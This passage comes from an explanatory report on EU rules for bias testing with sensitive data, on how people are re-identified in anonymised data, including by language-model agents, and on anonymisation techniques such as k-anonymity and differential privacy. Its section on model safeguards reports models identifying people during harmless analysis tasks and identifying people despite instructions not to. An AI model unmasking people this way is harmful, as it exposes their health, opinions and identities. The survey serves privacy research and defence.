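"Strictly necessary" means more than useful. The agency would have to consider whether it could answer its question with invented CVs. If it could not, it would still have to justify each attribute and the number of people it records. It would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. An agency with 200,000 applicants would therefore struggle to justify recording everybody's ethnicity. Gender and age are not special categories, so testing for bias against women or older applicants needs only an ordinary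 legal ground.

The ban on sharing could obstruct some of the most protective methods. Lighthouse, for example, depends on an outside partner to assign the sensitive labels and send them back. A processor working on the agency's instructions may not count as another party, though the text is unclear. Sharing with an independent university that held the data in its own right would be harder to reconcile with the ban.

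The duty to delete also makes later testing harder. Bias can return when a developer updates a model or when different people start to apply. An agency that deleted its applicants' ethnicity data after correcting the program must then collect new data to check it again. The alternative would be a permanent register of applicants' ethnicity, which the lawmakers evidently wanted to avoid.

### The dispute over the wider exception

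The legislators' main reason was that bias can also arise outside high-risk systems and from causes other than developers' actions. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could shut certain groups out of public services. They describe finding and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, a phrase from the Article 9 GDPR exception on which the provision rests.

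In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle. They accepted that undetected bias may endanger more people than the testing does, but wanted the exception to cover lower-risk systems only if the possible harm was serious enough to justify using such data. They also objected to the European Commission's proposal to replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary", and asked for examples.

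They got part of what they asked for. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the European Parliament both restored the strict necessity requirement. The preamble now includes the example of permits and licences. The final text limits the kinds of bias covered but sets no explicit threshold for how serious the harm must be.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, opposed the extension outright. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), its joint paper with Amnesty International and others, warns that the use of sensitive data will become routine in AI development. The paper describes pseudonymisation as a weak safeguard for detailed records and identifies a gap in oversight, because systems outside the high-risk class escape most of the AI Act's requirements. This gap is partial because, as the EDPB and EDPS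 stress, the GDPR applies in full and data protection authorities supervise any use of Article 4a. However, those authorities will often learn of a case only if somebody complains, and applicants may not know that a test took place.

The European Disability Forum (EDF) objects that organisations can use people's data without asking them and can decide for themselves whether they have kept within the limits. "Bias mitigation must not become a loophole for unpaid data extraction", it writes in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*. Its examples are recordings of sign language and of people with atypical speech, which are valuable to companies whose products work badly for those groups. The briefing also reports that more than 80 children's and mental-health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data. Article 4a contains no such exclusion.

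The lack of a consent requirement matters most where an organisation already has the data or can infer it. An employer that wants to know its applicants' ethnicity usually has to ask, and they can decline to answer, but a hospital or benefits office could use the disability records it already has without asking anyone.

EDF's worry about extraction concerns the word "correction". Comparing error rates requires data from a few hundred people, and none of their data goes into the product. Correcting a speech recogniser that fails for people with atypical speech may mean training it on thousands of their recordings. Article 4a doesn't clearly separate these two uses of data. The company must delete the recordings afterwards, but it can keep the improved model.

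## How people are re-identified in data without names

Suppose that a recruitment agency deletes the names from a table of nine invented job applicants before it gives the table to a developer:

| No. | Birth year | Postcode | Gender label | Health note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1984 | 1011 | Woman | Diabetes |
| 2 | 1985 | 1011 | Woman | None |
| 3 | 1984 | 1012 | Man | Asthma |
| 4 | 1985 | 1012 | Man | None |
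| 5 | 1986 | 1011 | Man | Depression |
| 6 | 1987 | 1012 | Man | Depression |
| 7 | 1986 | 1013 | Woman | None |
| 8 | 1987 | 1011 | Woman | Asthma |
| 9 | 1985 | 1011 | Non-binary | None |

Birth year, postcode and gender are quasi-identifiers, and every applicant has a different combination of the three. If the agency also deletes the gender column, applicants 2 and 9 have the same combination of birth year and postcode, but the other seven are still unique.

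### Uniqueness, linkage and inference

A colleague who knows that a woman born in 1984 and living in postcode 1011 has applied can find her row, because it is the only one with those details, and read that she has diabetes. A stranger would have more trouble identifying her. If 10,000 people of all ages live in that postcode, about 60 are women born in 1984, and the stranger can't tell from the table which of them applied.

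Linkage means matching the rows to another dataset that contains names. The stranger might search a professional network where members publish their birth year, town and pronouns. If only one non-binary member was born in 1985 and lives in postcode 1011, that member's profile probably gives applicant 9's name.

The best-known example of re-identifying someone by linking datasets is that of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney used his full birth date, ZIP code (the US postcode) and gender to find his record in medical data without names. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 to show how such matching works. The list had 54,805 voters, but the city had about 96,000 residents, so someone who is unique on the list may share all three details with an unregistered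 resident, and the match could be wrong.

Someone can infer information about a person without finding that person's row. Both men in the table who were born after 1985 have the note "depression", so anyone who knows that a man of that age applied learns about his depression without knowing whether he is applicant 5 or 6. Deleting the gender column doesn't fully protect applicants 2 and 9 either, because both have the note "none".

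Comparing two totals can also reveal information about one person. In an example from the EDPB, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and an internal report puts the combined pay of a team containing five of them at €480,000. The sixth engineer therefore earns €70,000. Sometimes a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive, for instance when a job applicant's current employer doesn't know about the job search.

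### How many people are unique

Suppose that *N* people are spread evenly and at random over *M* possible combinations of details. A person is unique if none of the other *N* − 1 people has the same combination. Each of them has a different one with probability 1 − 1/*M*, so

P(unique) = (1 − 1/*M*)^(*N* − 1) ≈ e^(−*N*/*M*)

In an area of 10,000 people whose ages span 80 years, there are 365 × 80 = 29,200 possible birth dates, and about 71% of the people have one that nobody else in the area shares. Adding a gender label with two values doubles the number of combinations to 58,400 and raises the share of people with a unique combination to about 84%. People with rare labels are easier to single out. If 50 of the 10,000 are recorded as non-binary, each of them has a 99.8% chance of being the only one with that label and birth date.

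Real populations are spread unevenly. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) applied the same calculation to census counts for every combination of ZIP code, gender and year of age, assuming only that births fall evenly over the year.

| Known, besides gender and ZIP code | Formula, area of 10,000 | Golle, US population in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | Almost 0% | 0.2% |
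| Year and month of birth | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Full date of birth | 84% | 63.3% |

The formula's estimates are too low in the first two rows because some ZIP codes have very few residents of a given age. Its estimate is too high in the last row because many Americans live in larger ZIP codes; for a ZIP code with 25,000 residents, the formula gives 65%. A typical American under 50 belongs to a group of about 200 people with the same gender, ZIP code and birth year, but adding the day and month of birth makes most of them unique.

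Sweeney had estimated a higher figure, 87.1%, from the 1990 census. Golle got only 61% for the same year and could not explain the difference, though he suspected that the 1990 tables were less detailed. Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for much of the difference. Sweeney divided each ZIP code into age bands and counted everyone in a band as unique if the band had no more people than possible combinations of birth date and sex. The band from 19 to 24 has 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. If exactly 4,380 people of that age live in a ZIP code, the rule counts them all as unique, whereas the formula gives 37%.

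The rule can also count too few people as unique. A ZIP code on a university campus in New York State had 4,666 people in that band, so Sweeney counted none of them as unique, though the formula estimates that 34% were. But most Americans lived in bands below the limit, where the rule counts too many. Golle's 63% is the safer figure, although researchers still often quote 87%.

Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports Sweeney's test of how many volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who publish their DNA, could be named. Of 1,130 volunteers, about 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and gender. Sweeney's team looked for the same details in voter rolls and other public records and named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. Someone whose combination of details is unique still can't be named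 this way if they don't appear in the public records.

### Films, places and longer records

The list of films someone has rated can work as a quasi-identifier, even without a birth date or postcode. In 2006 Netflix published the ratings of about 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes an algorithm that compares a few ratings known from elsewhere with every record. It gives more weight to rarely rated films, because thousands of people have rated any blockbuster. It reports a match only if the best candidate scores clearly higher than the second best.

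According to Schneier on Security's *Anonymity and the Netflix Dataset*, someone who knows eight of a subscriber's ratings can pick out that subscriber's record for 99% of the records in the dataset, even if two of the ratings are wrong and the dates are up to two weeks off. Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the Netflix records with reviews by about 50 Internet Movie Database users. They identified two of these reviewers as Netflix subscribers, whose full records suggested their political views. The trial shows that such linkage is possible, but it was too small to establish how many subscribers were exposed.

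In a 2019 retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov trace the idea of identifying people by combinations of ordinary facts back at least 60 years. Long records contain many such facts, and an outsider needs only a few of them to identify someone.

Locations are even more distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, analysed 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave the nearest antenna and the hour of each call or message. Four such points, chosen at random from a person's record, were enough to single out 95% of the people. A relative, a colleague or anyone who reads a person's public posts could easily know four points. The records can also be used to infer where someone lives, because a phone is usually at its owner's home overnight.

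Some scholars objected that such results hold only for small datasets, since larger ones contain more people with similar movements. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this objection on three months of location data. They found that uniqueness falls slowly as a dataset grows, and estimated that four points would still single out 93% of 60 million people. They proved mathematically that the share would be at least 22% with four points and at least 87% with five.

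### From a sample to a whole population

A match can be reliable even when a dataset covers only a small part of the population. The owner of a dataset covering 1% of a country can object that a record unique in the data may fit several people outside it, so nobody can be sure of a match. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and de Montjoye used a sample to model how people's characteristics combine, and from this estimated how likely a match is to be the right person. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. A data broker may know that many facts about someone, though a neighbour rarely will.

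In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, the same three researchers, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), look for a general rule. They measure "correctness", the share of people a technique matches to the right record. When two people share a combination, a guess has a 50% chance of matching either of them correctly. In the table of applicants without the gender column, seven people have a 100% chance of a correct match and two have a 50% chance. The expected number of correct matches is therefore eight out of nine, a correctness of 89%.

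Re-identification techniques become less accurate as the number of candidates grows, but the rate of decline varies widely. Rocher and colleagues describe the decline with a law that uses two numbers. One measures how much information the known details carry on average, and the other measures how common rare combinations are. The law closely fitted 476 curves from real and artificial data. For example, if a technique correctly identifies 99% of people among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000, the law predicts about 21% among 10,000.

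Their forecasts for very large populations differ sharply between techniques:

- A face-recognition program from Google would pick the right person from one photograph 62% of the time among 7.53 billion people.
- Simple technical details of a web browser would correctly identify 75% of 4 billion devices.
- A program that recognises authors by their writing style works well among a few hundred people, but its success drops quickly above 100 to 1,000.

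The figure for faces is very rough. When the researchers forecast correctness for populations ten times the size of their tests, the typical error was 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the kind of technique. At a thousand times the size, it was 23 to 33 points. The face-recognition program was tested on a million faces, so the forecast for the whole world covers a population more than 7,000 times larger than the test.

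### How often this happens outside research

Researchers carried out nearly all the re-identifications above, and critics say these cases exaggerate the danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls Sweeney's genome study important but denies that it is an indictment of de-identification. Weld's data included a full birth date, which a careful publisher would have removed.

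The best evidence for the critics is a 2011 review by Khaled El Emam and colleagues, *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. They found 14 published attacks, which on average re-identified 26% of the records. Only two of the 14 targeted data that had been de-identified according to an existing standard. One of those two, on health data, re-identified about 0.013% of the records. This suggests that many of the famous datasets were badly prepared.

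Published attacks are a poor measure of how often re-identification happens. A stalker or an insurer who finds someone in a dataset has no reason to publish the result, and the person identified will seldom find out. Average success rates also don't show who is most at risk. Rocher and colleagues point out that even if a technique is right for only 5% of people, some of them may be easy to identify. The amount of outside information that someone could match with a published dataset also keeps growing.

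The critics are probably right that an ordinary record in a carefully prepared table is unlikely to be re-identified. Their evidence is weaker for detailed records such as location traces, and it dates from a time when each attack needed a specialist and a lot of work. The EDPB expects AI, and especially AI agents, to reduce the time and cost further.

### Old attacks with new tools

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with two language models from 2025. They drew 1,000 subscribers from the published data, gave each model a few of one subscriber's ratings with some stars and dates altered, and asked it in ordinary English to find the matching record. Given two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 53%, compared with 56% to 60% for the older, specialised method. Given eight ratings, all three succeeded in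 at least 97% of cases.

The models were therefore not always more accurate, and 1,000 candidates is far fewer than the 500,000 in the Netflix data. But the models removed the need for a researcher to design and tune an algorithm.

Ko and colleagues also studied the search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. They picked 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests, excluding any in which users had searched for their own names. A model with web access traced 10 of the 40 to a specific person, and the researchers could confirm each match from public evidence. Because they had chosen promising histories, the result doesn't mean that a quarter of AOL's users are traceable. Those 10 people's searches about illness, debt or family trouble can now be linked to their names, 20 years after AOL released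 them.

### Guessing attributes and matching accounts

People who avoid stating their age or town may still reveal them in what they write. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (2024), by Robin Staab and colleagues, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre typical of Melbourne. The study had GPT-4 and other models guess attributes such as location, age, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and it worked much faster than human readers at roughly a hundredth of the cost. Human readers had decided which answers counted as right, so the test measured how well models can replace a careful reader, and a guess marked right could still be wrong about the writer.

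Such guesses turn free text into something like the table of applicants, with an approximate birth year, a town and a gender for each writer. Someone can then look for a matching person elsewhere. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they already knew because the users had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify each user. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

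In a larger test, a system built on language models searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those of 987 LinkedIn users. It found 45% of the 987 accounts when set so that 99% of its answers were right. An adapted version of the Netflix algorithm found 0.1%, because it needs data organised in columns and can't make much use of ordinary comments.

The system also worked well with many candidates. When up to 10% of its answers were allowed to be wrong, the share of people it correctly identified fell only from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. Rocher and colleagues had forecast a much steeper fall for programs that recognise authors by their writing style. Lermen and colleagues' system mainly uses what people disclose about their lives, and the combination of a job, a town and an unusual hobby remains distinctive in a large population.

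People who have written more are much easier to re-identify. Lermen and colleagues split the film comments of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two artificial accounts, then tried to match the pairs. At the same 10% error rate, they matched 3% of users whose two accounts had only one film in common, but 48% of those whose accounts had ten or more in common.

These success rates would probably be lower for people who try to stay hidden. Users who link their LinkedIn profile evidently didn't mind being known, and may have written more freely than someone with a secret account. The researchers studied these users because they could not check their answers for people whose identities were unknown, and they considered it unethical to unmask real pseudonymous users of these forums.

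### Interviews with professionals

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI asked professionals how they use AI at work, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the 125 interviews with scientists and selected 24 that mentioned published work. A model with web search linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Some were single-author dissertations, which identified the interviewee, while others narrowed the search to a group of co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

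Other researchers have since examined the same interviews, including those behind *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) and Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*.

| Study | Interviews attempted | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 |
| *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* | All 1,250 | 53 (4.2%) |
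| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) |

The researchers judged the matches by comparing the interviews with public sources, and had no list of participants' names to check them against. They also counted matches differently, and the 53 include cases that led to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Even so, the two studies of all 1,250 interviews suggest that current tools can trace a few per cent of them.

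Those few people may have a lot to lose. Li found participants who doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their employer or a journal might forbid. The script for the general workforce included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A participant could easily have taken the promise in the script to mean that Anthropic would protect their identity.

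Wen and Li used a model to generate 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, so that they could check each identification against a known answer. The transcripts left out the names, and the researchers blocked the forum from the search results. The five best of 15 set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Models have improved quickly at this task. On 143 of the interviews, each of which at least one system had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95%.

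Wen and Li warn against applying the 47% figure to the general population, because everyone in the test had public web pages about their work. Blocking web access would not fully protect such people, since three models whose parameters are public named 15% to 28% of them without any search, using only what they had retained from training. In the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct, so an attacker could discard most of the mistakes by keeping only those names.

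### Limits of model safeguards

AI companies can train their models to refuse to identify people, but many steps in re-identification attacks look like ordinary research, such as summarising a text or searching for a publication. Models also sometimes identify people without being asked for a name. In a test with constructed data, Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 harmless analysis tasks, and it linked the records to the right individual in 16 of 20 cases.

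Wen and Li instructed the systems not to identify anyone, which reduced the average share of people named from 75% to 22% on the 143 interviews. But in 37% of the cases where a system withheld the name, its searches had already found a page that contained it. Two of the five most successful set-ups ran on models with public parameters, whose users can leave that instruction out.

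## Anonymising tables and statistics

After the recruitment agency deleted the names from its table, a colleague could still recognise all nine applicants by birth year, postcode and gender. The agency can make these details vaguer, replace the rows with totals that include random errors, or replace the applicants with invented ones. Computer scientists devised several of these techniques to fix a weakness in an earlier one. All the techniques lose some detail, and they tend to lose the most about people with rare characteristics, such as the one non-binary applicant.

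### k-anonymity

After the Weld case, Sweeney (2002), in *K-Anonymity*, proposed a test for tables that an organisation wants to share. A table is *k*-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 other records in it. The agency can try to reach *k* = 2 by grouping birth years in pairs and removing the last digit of the postcode:

| No. | Birth years | Postcode | Gender label | Health notes |
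|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1984–85 | 101* | Woman | Diabetes, none |
| 3, 4 | 1984–85 | 101* | Man | Asthma, none |
| 5, 6 | 1986–87 | 101* | Man | Depression, depression |
| 7, 8 | 1986–87 | 101* | Woman | None, asthma |
| 9 | 1984–85 | 101* | Non-binary | None |

Eight applicants now each share their birth year, postcode and gender with one other applicant. Applicant 9 matches nobody, so the agency has to delete that row. Someone who knows only those three details about an applicant then has at most a 1 in 2 chance of picking the right row. In general, the chance is at most 1 in *k* if at least *k* rows share each combination of details.

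But grouping does not protect the two men with depression, because anyone who knows that one of them applied can still learn his condition without finding the right row. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, call this a homogeneity attack and estimate how often it would work. If a table has 60,000 records in groups of five, and a sensitive column has three equally common values, all five members share a value in about 1 group in 81, which exposes some 740 people.

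An outsider may also know something that rules out a value or makes it unlikely. In another of their examples, a Japanese patient belongs to a group whose members have either heart disease or a viral infection. Heart disease is rare among Japanese people, so a friend can conclude that the patient almost certainly has the infection.

### l-diversity

Machanavajjhala and colleagues therefore added a condition on the sensitive column. A table is *l*-diverse if every group of matching records contains at least *l* "well-represented" sensitive values, which in the simplest version means at least *l* different values. An outsider then has to rule out at least *l* − 1 values to be sure which one belongs to a particular person.

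The agency can meet this condition by dropping the gender column:

| Birth years | Postcode | Applicants | Health notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | 101* | 5 | None (3), diabetes, asthma |
| 1986–87 | 101* | 4 | Depression (2), none, asthma |

Now *k* is 4, each group has three different health values, and applicant 9 can stay in the table. But a developer who receives this version can't test a hiring program for gender bias.

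Counting different values says little about how common each one is. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If *p* is the share of a group with a given value, every group must satisfy

−Σ *p* log *p* ≥ log *l*

The shares in the younger group are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of log 2.83. The entropy of the older group, where three of the five people have no condition, is only log 2.59. The table therefore passes for *l* = 2 but fails for *l* = 3.

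Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, showed that a table can satisfy even the entropy version and still allow a serious disclosure. In their example, 1% of 10,000 people have tested positive for a virus. A group with 49 positive results and one negative is as diverse as a group with one positive and 49 negative. But anyone who knows that a person is in the first group can infer a 98% chance that the person has the virus.

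Different values in a group can also reveal nearly the same information. If the members' diagnoses are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, the group has three different values, but every member has a stomach disease.

The rule can also remove more detail than privacy requires. Hardly anyone would mind being known as one of the 99% who tested negative, but *l*-diversity requires a positive result in every group. With only 100 positive results, the table can have at most 100 groups, so the publisher has to make everyone's details less precise.

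### t-closeness

Li and colleagues proposed comparing each group with the whole table. A table has *t*-closeness if, in every group, the distribution of the sensitive attribute is at most a distance *t* from its distribution in the whole table. For categories such as health notes, the distance can be half the sum of the differences between the shares:

| Health note | Whole table | Born 1986–87 | Difference in points |
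|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 25% | −19.4 |
| Asthma | 22.2% | 25% | +2.8 |
| Depression | 22.2% | 50% | +27.8 |
| Diabetes | 11.1% | 0% | −11.1 |

The absolute differences add up to 61.1 percentage points, and the distance is half that, about 0.31. The older group is closer, at 0.24. If the agency wanted *t* = 0.1, it would have to merge the two groups and drop birth years altogether.

For numbers such as salaries, Li and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of a group's distribution one would have to move, and how far, to match the distribution in the whole table. In a table with nine salaries from 3,000 to 11,000, the group {3,000, 4,000, 5,000} has a distance of 0.375 and the group {6,000, 8,000, 11,000} has a distance of 0.167. The simpler measure gives 0.67 for both, although one can tell that everyone in the first group is badly paid.

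Li and colleagues accept that a low *t* limits what researchers can learn about the link between quasi-identifiers and the sensitive attribute. This would hinder a study of whether younger applicants are more often depressed.

### More columns and repeated releases

*t*-closeness also fails if the agency publishes more than one version. Suppose a tenth applicant, who was born in 1986 and has epilepsy, applies a month later and the agency publishes the table again. The new version has *k* = 5, at least three health values in each group and a distance of 0.30, so it scores at least as well as the old one. But "epilepsy" now appears in the younger group for the first time, and anyone who knows who applied that month can infer that this person has it. Sweeney had already warned that people could be re-identified in *k*-anonymous releases unless the publisher also followed certain policies.

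Extra columns cause a different problem because they split people into smaller groups. Suppose a table has 100,000 applicants and each column has four equally common values. Five columns give 1,024 possible combinations, with about 98 people in each. Ten columns give more than a million combinations, so most people are alone in theirs. The publisher has to merge values or delete columns until the groups are large enough again. *l*-diversity and *t*-closeness depend on the same groups and usually need even bigger ones.

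The publisher also has to decide which columns outsiders might know. This is manageable when the columns are birth year and postcode, but in the Netflix data every rating could help to identify someone. With hundreds of such columns, hardly any two people have the same values in all of them.

Publishing counts instead of rows does not by itself prevent the disclosure of personal information. The EDPB gives the example of a chart of diagnoses broken down by sex, birth year and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these three details about a person, and knows that the person is in the data, can still infer the diagnosis.

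### Differential privacy

With differential privacy, the publisher doesn't have to guess what outsiders know. The method limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets that differ in one person. A computation *A* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible output *O*,

P[*A*(*D*₁) = *O*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A*(*D*₂) = *O*]

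The computation has to involve chance, since otherwise one person's data could change the output with certainty. If epsilon is close to 0, any given output is almost equally likely with and without that person's data. A larger epsilon allows a bigger difference between the two probabilities.

Suppose the agency wants to publish how many applicants have depression. The true count is 2, and adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. The agency adds to the count a random number *x* from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and has density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|*x*|). With ε = 1, this noise is between −3 and 3 in 95% of cases.

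Suppose the published result is 3.2, which is the true count of 2 plus noise of 1.2. If one of the two people with depression had not applied, the true count would have been 1, and the noise would have had to be 2.2. Noise of 2.2 is less likely than noise of 1.2 by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and the factor would not be larger for any other published result. A reader can therefore never be sure that a particular person was counted.

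The reader also cannot learn much about nine applicants from a number that may be off by 3. The same noise would hardly matter in a table of 200,000 applicants, of whom 20,000 have depression.

People can also add the noise themselves, before anyone collects their answers. Ted's privacy blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* describes a survey about illegal drugs. Each participant secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands on heads. If it lands on tails, a second flip decides between "yes" and "no". Drug users answer "yes" 75% of the time and others 25%, a ratio of 3, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1. If 400 of 1,000 people answer "yes", about 250 of those answers come from the second flip. The other 150 are "yes" answers among roughly 500 truthful ones, so around 30% of the participants use drugs.

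### What epsilon means

Epsilon limits how far an attacker's suspicion can rise. If the attacker starts with a probability *p* that someone is in the data, the probability after seeing the output is at most

e^ε × *p* / (e^ε × *p* + 1 − *p*)

| Epsilon | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |
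| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

An epsilon of 1 leaves an attacker with real doubt. At 8, the formula allows an attacker to go from a vague suspicion to near certainty, so a publisher's claim to use differential privacy means little unless the publisher also gives the epsilon. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* is meant to help organisations judge such claims, and gives the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible.

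These percentages are upper limits that hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, and few attackers know that much. The limit is also lower for harder tasks. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) derives limits that depend only on the privacy parameters and the attacker's chance of success before seeing the output. For example, someone guessing a birth date from 29,200 possibilities starts with a 0.003% chance of being right. Even with ε = 5, the output can raise that to at most about 0.5%.

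Unlike *k*-anonymity, differential privacy has a simple rule for repeated releases: the epsilons add up. Two results with ε = 1 each have a combined epsilon of at most 2, and Ted gives a short proof. If the agency published a new count about the same applicants every month with ε = 1, the total would reach 12 within a year. Publishers therefore set a limit on the total, called the "privacy budget", and stop publishing results when they reach it.

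Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about an individual from general facts. If the published counts show that a third of night-shift nurses have back pain, a reader may suspect that Marta Lindqvist, a night-shift nurse, has it too, whether or not she took part. Differential privacy also does not protect the original table, which the agency still holds and a hacker could steal.

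### Training a model with differential privacy

Developers can train a whole model under the same kind of limit. During ordinary training, software calculates a "gradient" for each example, which is a list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the model's error on that example. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) summarises the private version, which works like this:

1. The software draws a random batch of examples and calculates the gradient of each.
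2. It clips the gradients. Any gradient longer than a fixed limit *C* is shortened to *C*, so no example can have an unlimited effect.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to *C*.
4. It changes the parameters accordingly and repeats the process with a new batch, keeping a running total of the privacy budget.

The guarantee for this method has a second number, delta, added to the right-hand side of the differential privacy formula. Delta allows for a small probability that the limit set by epsilon does not hold. Developers usually choose a delta smaller than 1 divided by the number of examples.

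*VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters trained from scratch using this method. The training text came from the same 13-trillion-token collection used for Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 passages, because noise matters less in a large sum. The resulting privacy guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about 1 in 9 billion.

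That guarantee covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens rather than everything about a person. Lindqvist's CV might fit into one passage, but a blogger's 500 posts would fill hundreds. The team also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For a passage that occurs seven times, the guarantee under the general rule weakens to an epsilon of 14, at which the ceiling is practically 100%. The same applies to a phone number that appears on seven websites. To protect people instead of passages, a developer would have to know which passages are about the same person, and nobody knows this for web text.

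VaultGemma has memorised much less of its training text than earlier Gemma models. The team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even allowing for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. The test would not detect a model that had memorised only a name and a phone number, which take up far fewer than 50 tokens.

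Private training made the model considerably less capable. The team compared it with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size that was trained in the ordinary way, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
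| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap between the two Google models comes from Gemma 3's newer training method, not from privacy protection. But the team itself puts private training roughly five years behind ordinary training.

The biggest loss in the table is in factual knowledge, which makes sense because a fact that occurs in only a few passages resembles a personal detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) had models write about various topics and scored how much of the text was factually correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2% and Gemma 3 averaged 51.9%. On science topics, they scored 39.5% and 50.4%.

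Developers can use less computing power by applying private training only in the last stage, when they adapt an existing model to their own data. A hospital could do this to protect its patients' records. The VaultGemma Team warns that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal data from its original training text.

### Whether small groups lose most

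Adding noise to published counts distorts error rates more for small groups than for large ones. Suppose an agency publishes how many applicants in each group its program wrongly rejected, with noise of up to 3 either way. In a group of 2,000, the noise changes the error rate by at most 0.15 percentage points. In a group of 20, it can change the rate by up to 15 points, enough to hide serious discrimination or to suggest some where there is none. NIST lists this among the hazards of differential privacy and warns that it can create or amplify bias.

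Both clipping and noise affect training. If the limit is 1, clipping leaves a gradient of length 0.8 unchanged but shortens one of length 4 by three-quarters. A model tends to make larger errors on kinds of people who are rare in its training data, so their examples often have longer gradients and lose more of their influence to clipping. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives this effect mathematically for a simple type of model.

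Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested it on six datasets. They trained ordinary models and private ones with ε = 5, and compared the gap in accuracy between two groups:

| Dataset and task | Groups compared | Did private training widen the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Men and women | Yes |
| LSAC (passing the bar exam) | Men and women | No |
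| Compas (re-arrest) | Men and women | Yes |
| ACSEmployment (having a job) | People with and without difficulty seeing | No |
| CelebA (gender from photographs) | Faces with and without glasses | Yes |
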